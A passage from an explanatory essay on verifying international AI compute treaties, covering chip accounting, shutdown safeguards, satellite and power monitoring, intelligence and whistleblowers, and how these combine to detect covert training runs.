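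Governments can build safeguards into declared chips but not into hidden ones. The draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and then to surrender or disable its large clusters. It also mentions stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, and placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Plan A could adopt any of these, but a country determined to leave might try to remove the safeguards first. The comparison with a halt therefore depends on how long removing them would take, as well as on the number of hidden chips.

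### Combining accounting with other evidence

Chip accounting need not catch every violation by itself, because all these proposals also rely on other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers and espionage. A gap that would be dangerous if inspectors had only sales records might be tolerable if other evidence was likely to expose a hidden project.

The methods differ in the size of site they can reveal. An appendix to MIRI's draft rates satellite images and power monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more. It suggests, for instance, visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a secret data centre. For clusters of 1,000 H100e, it rates satellite images as only somewhat useful and doesn't list power monitoring as useful. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, so to find sites that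 small, inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market.

Nuclear history supports the use of intelligence. According to Baker, international inspectors have investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because the United Nations had given inspectors unusual powers there after the country lost a war. These cases can't show what fraction of secret programmes the agencies find, because the number they missed is unknown.

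Intelligence can also be slow. The United States accused Russia of breaking their treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned intermediate-range missile. Baker thinks the delay probably did little strategic harm. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, and Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation. But a covert training run could finish in a few months, and a government could copy the resulting model far more easily than a missile.

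Whistleblowers might be faster, but their value depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 25% with 287 people and 71% with 1,254. The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI systems may also take over some of the work, so fewer people would know. But the published lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres.

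MIRI expects that a covert network of small sites would need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one, and concludes that the network would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. That seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker for five or ten larger sites, which would need far fewer people.

Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence "unclear", but still consider these methods valuable because they are relatively simple, have precedents and could be ready soon. The methods would also make accounting harder to defeat, because a government would need accomplices in factories, shipping firms or data centres to keep chips out of the records. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many employees of a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

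Accounting also helps the other methods, because a project with fewer chips takes longer and is more likely to be discovered before it finishes. Suppose that intelligence and whistleblowers together have a 44% chance of exposing a hidden project each year. A government with 20,000 H100e would need about four years to do a run of 10^27 FLOP, and the chance of discovery in that time would be 90%. With 200,000 H100e it would need less than five months, and the chance would be about 20%. These figures leave out construction and experiments, which would give investigators more time in both cases.

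The 44% is only an illustration, and no one has a reliable figure for the real rate, so negotiators can't work out how many more missing chips they could accept if they had a good whistleblower programme. They could estimate the rate for some methods by testing them, such as by having one team set up practice sites for another to find. It would be much harder to test whether engineers would report their own government.

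Different kinds of evidence also call for different responses. If a serial number is missing from a register, inspectors can ask the owner to produce the chip, but a tip from an anonymous engineer might take months to confirm. When signs of a violation are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and finally impose partial penalties or demand that some clusters pause.
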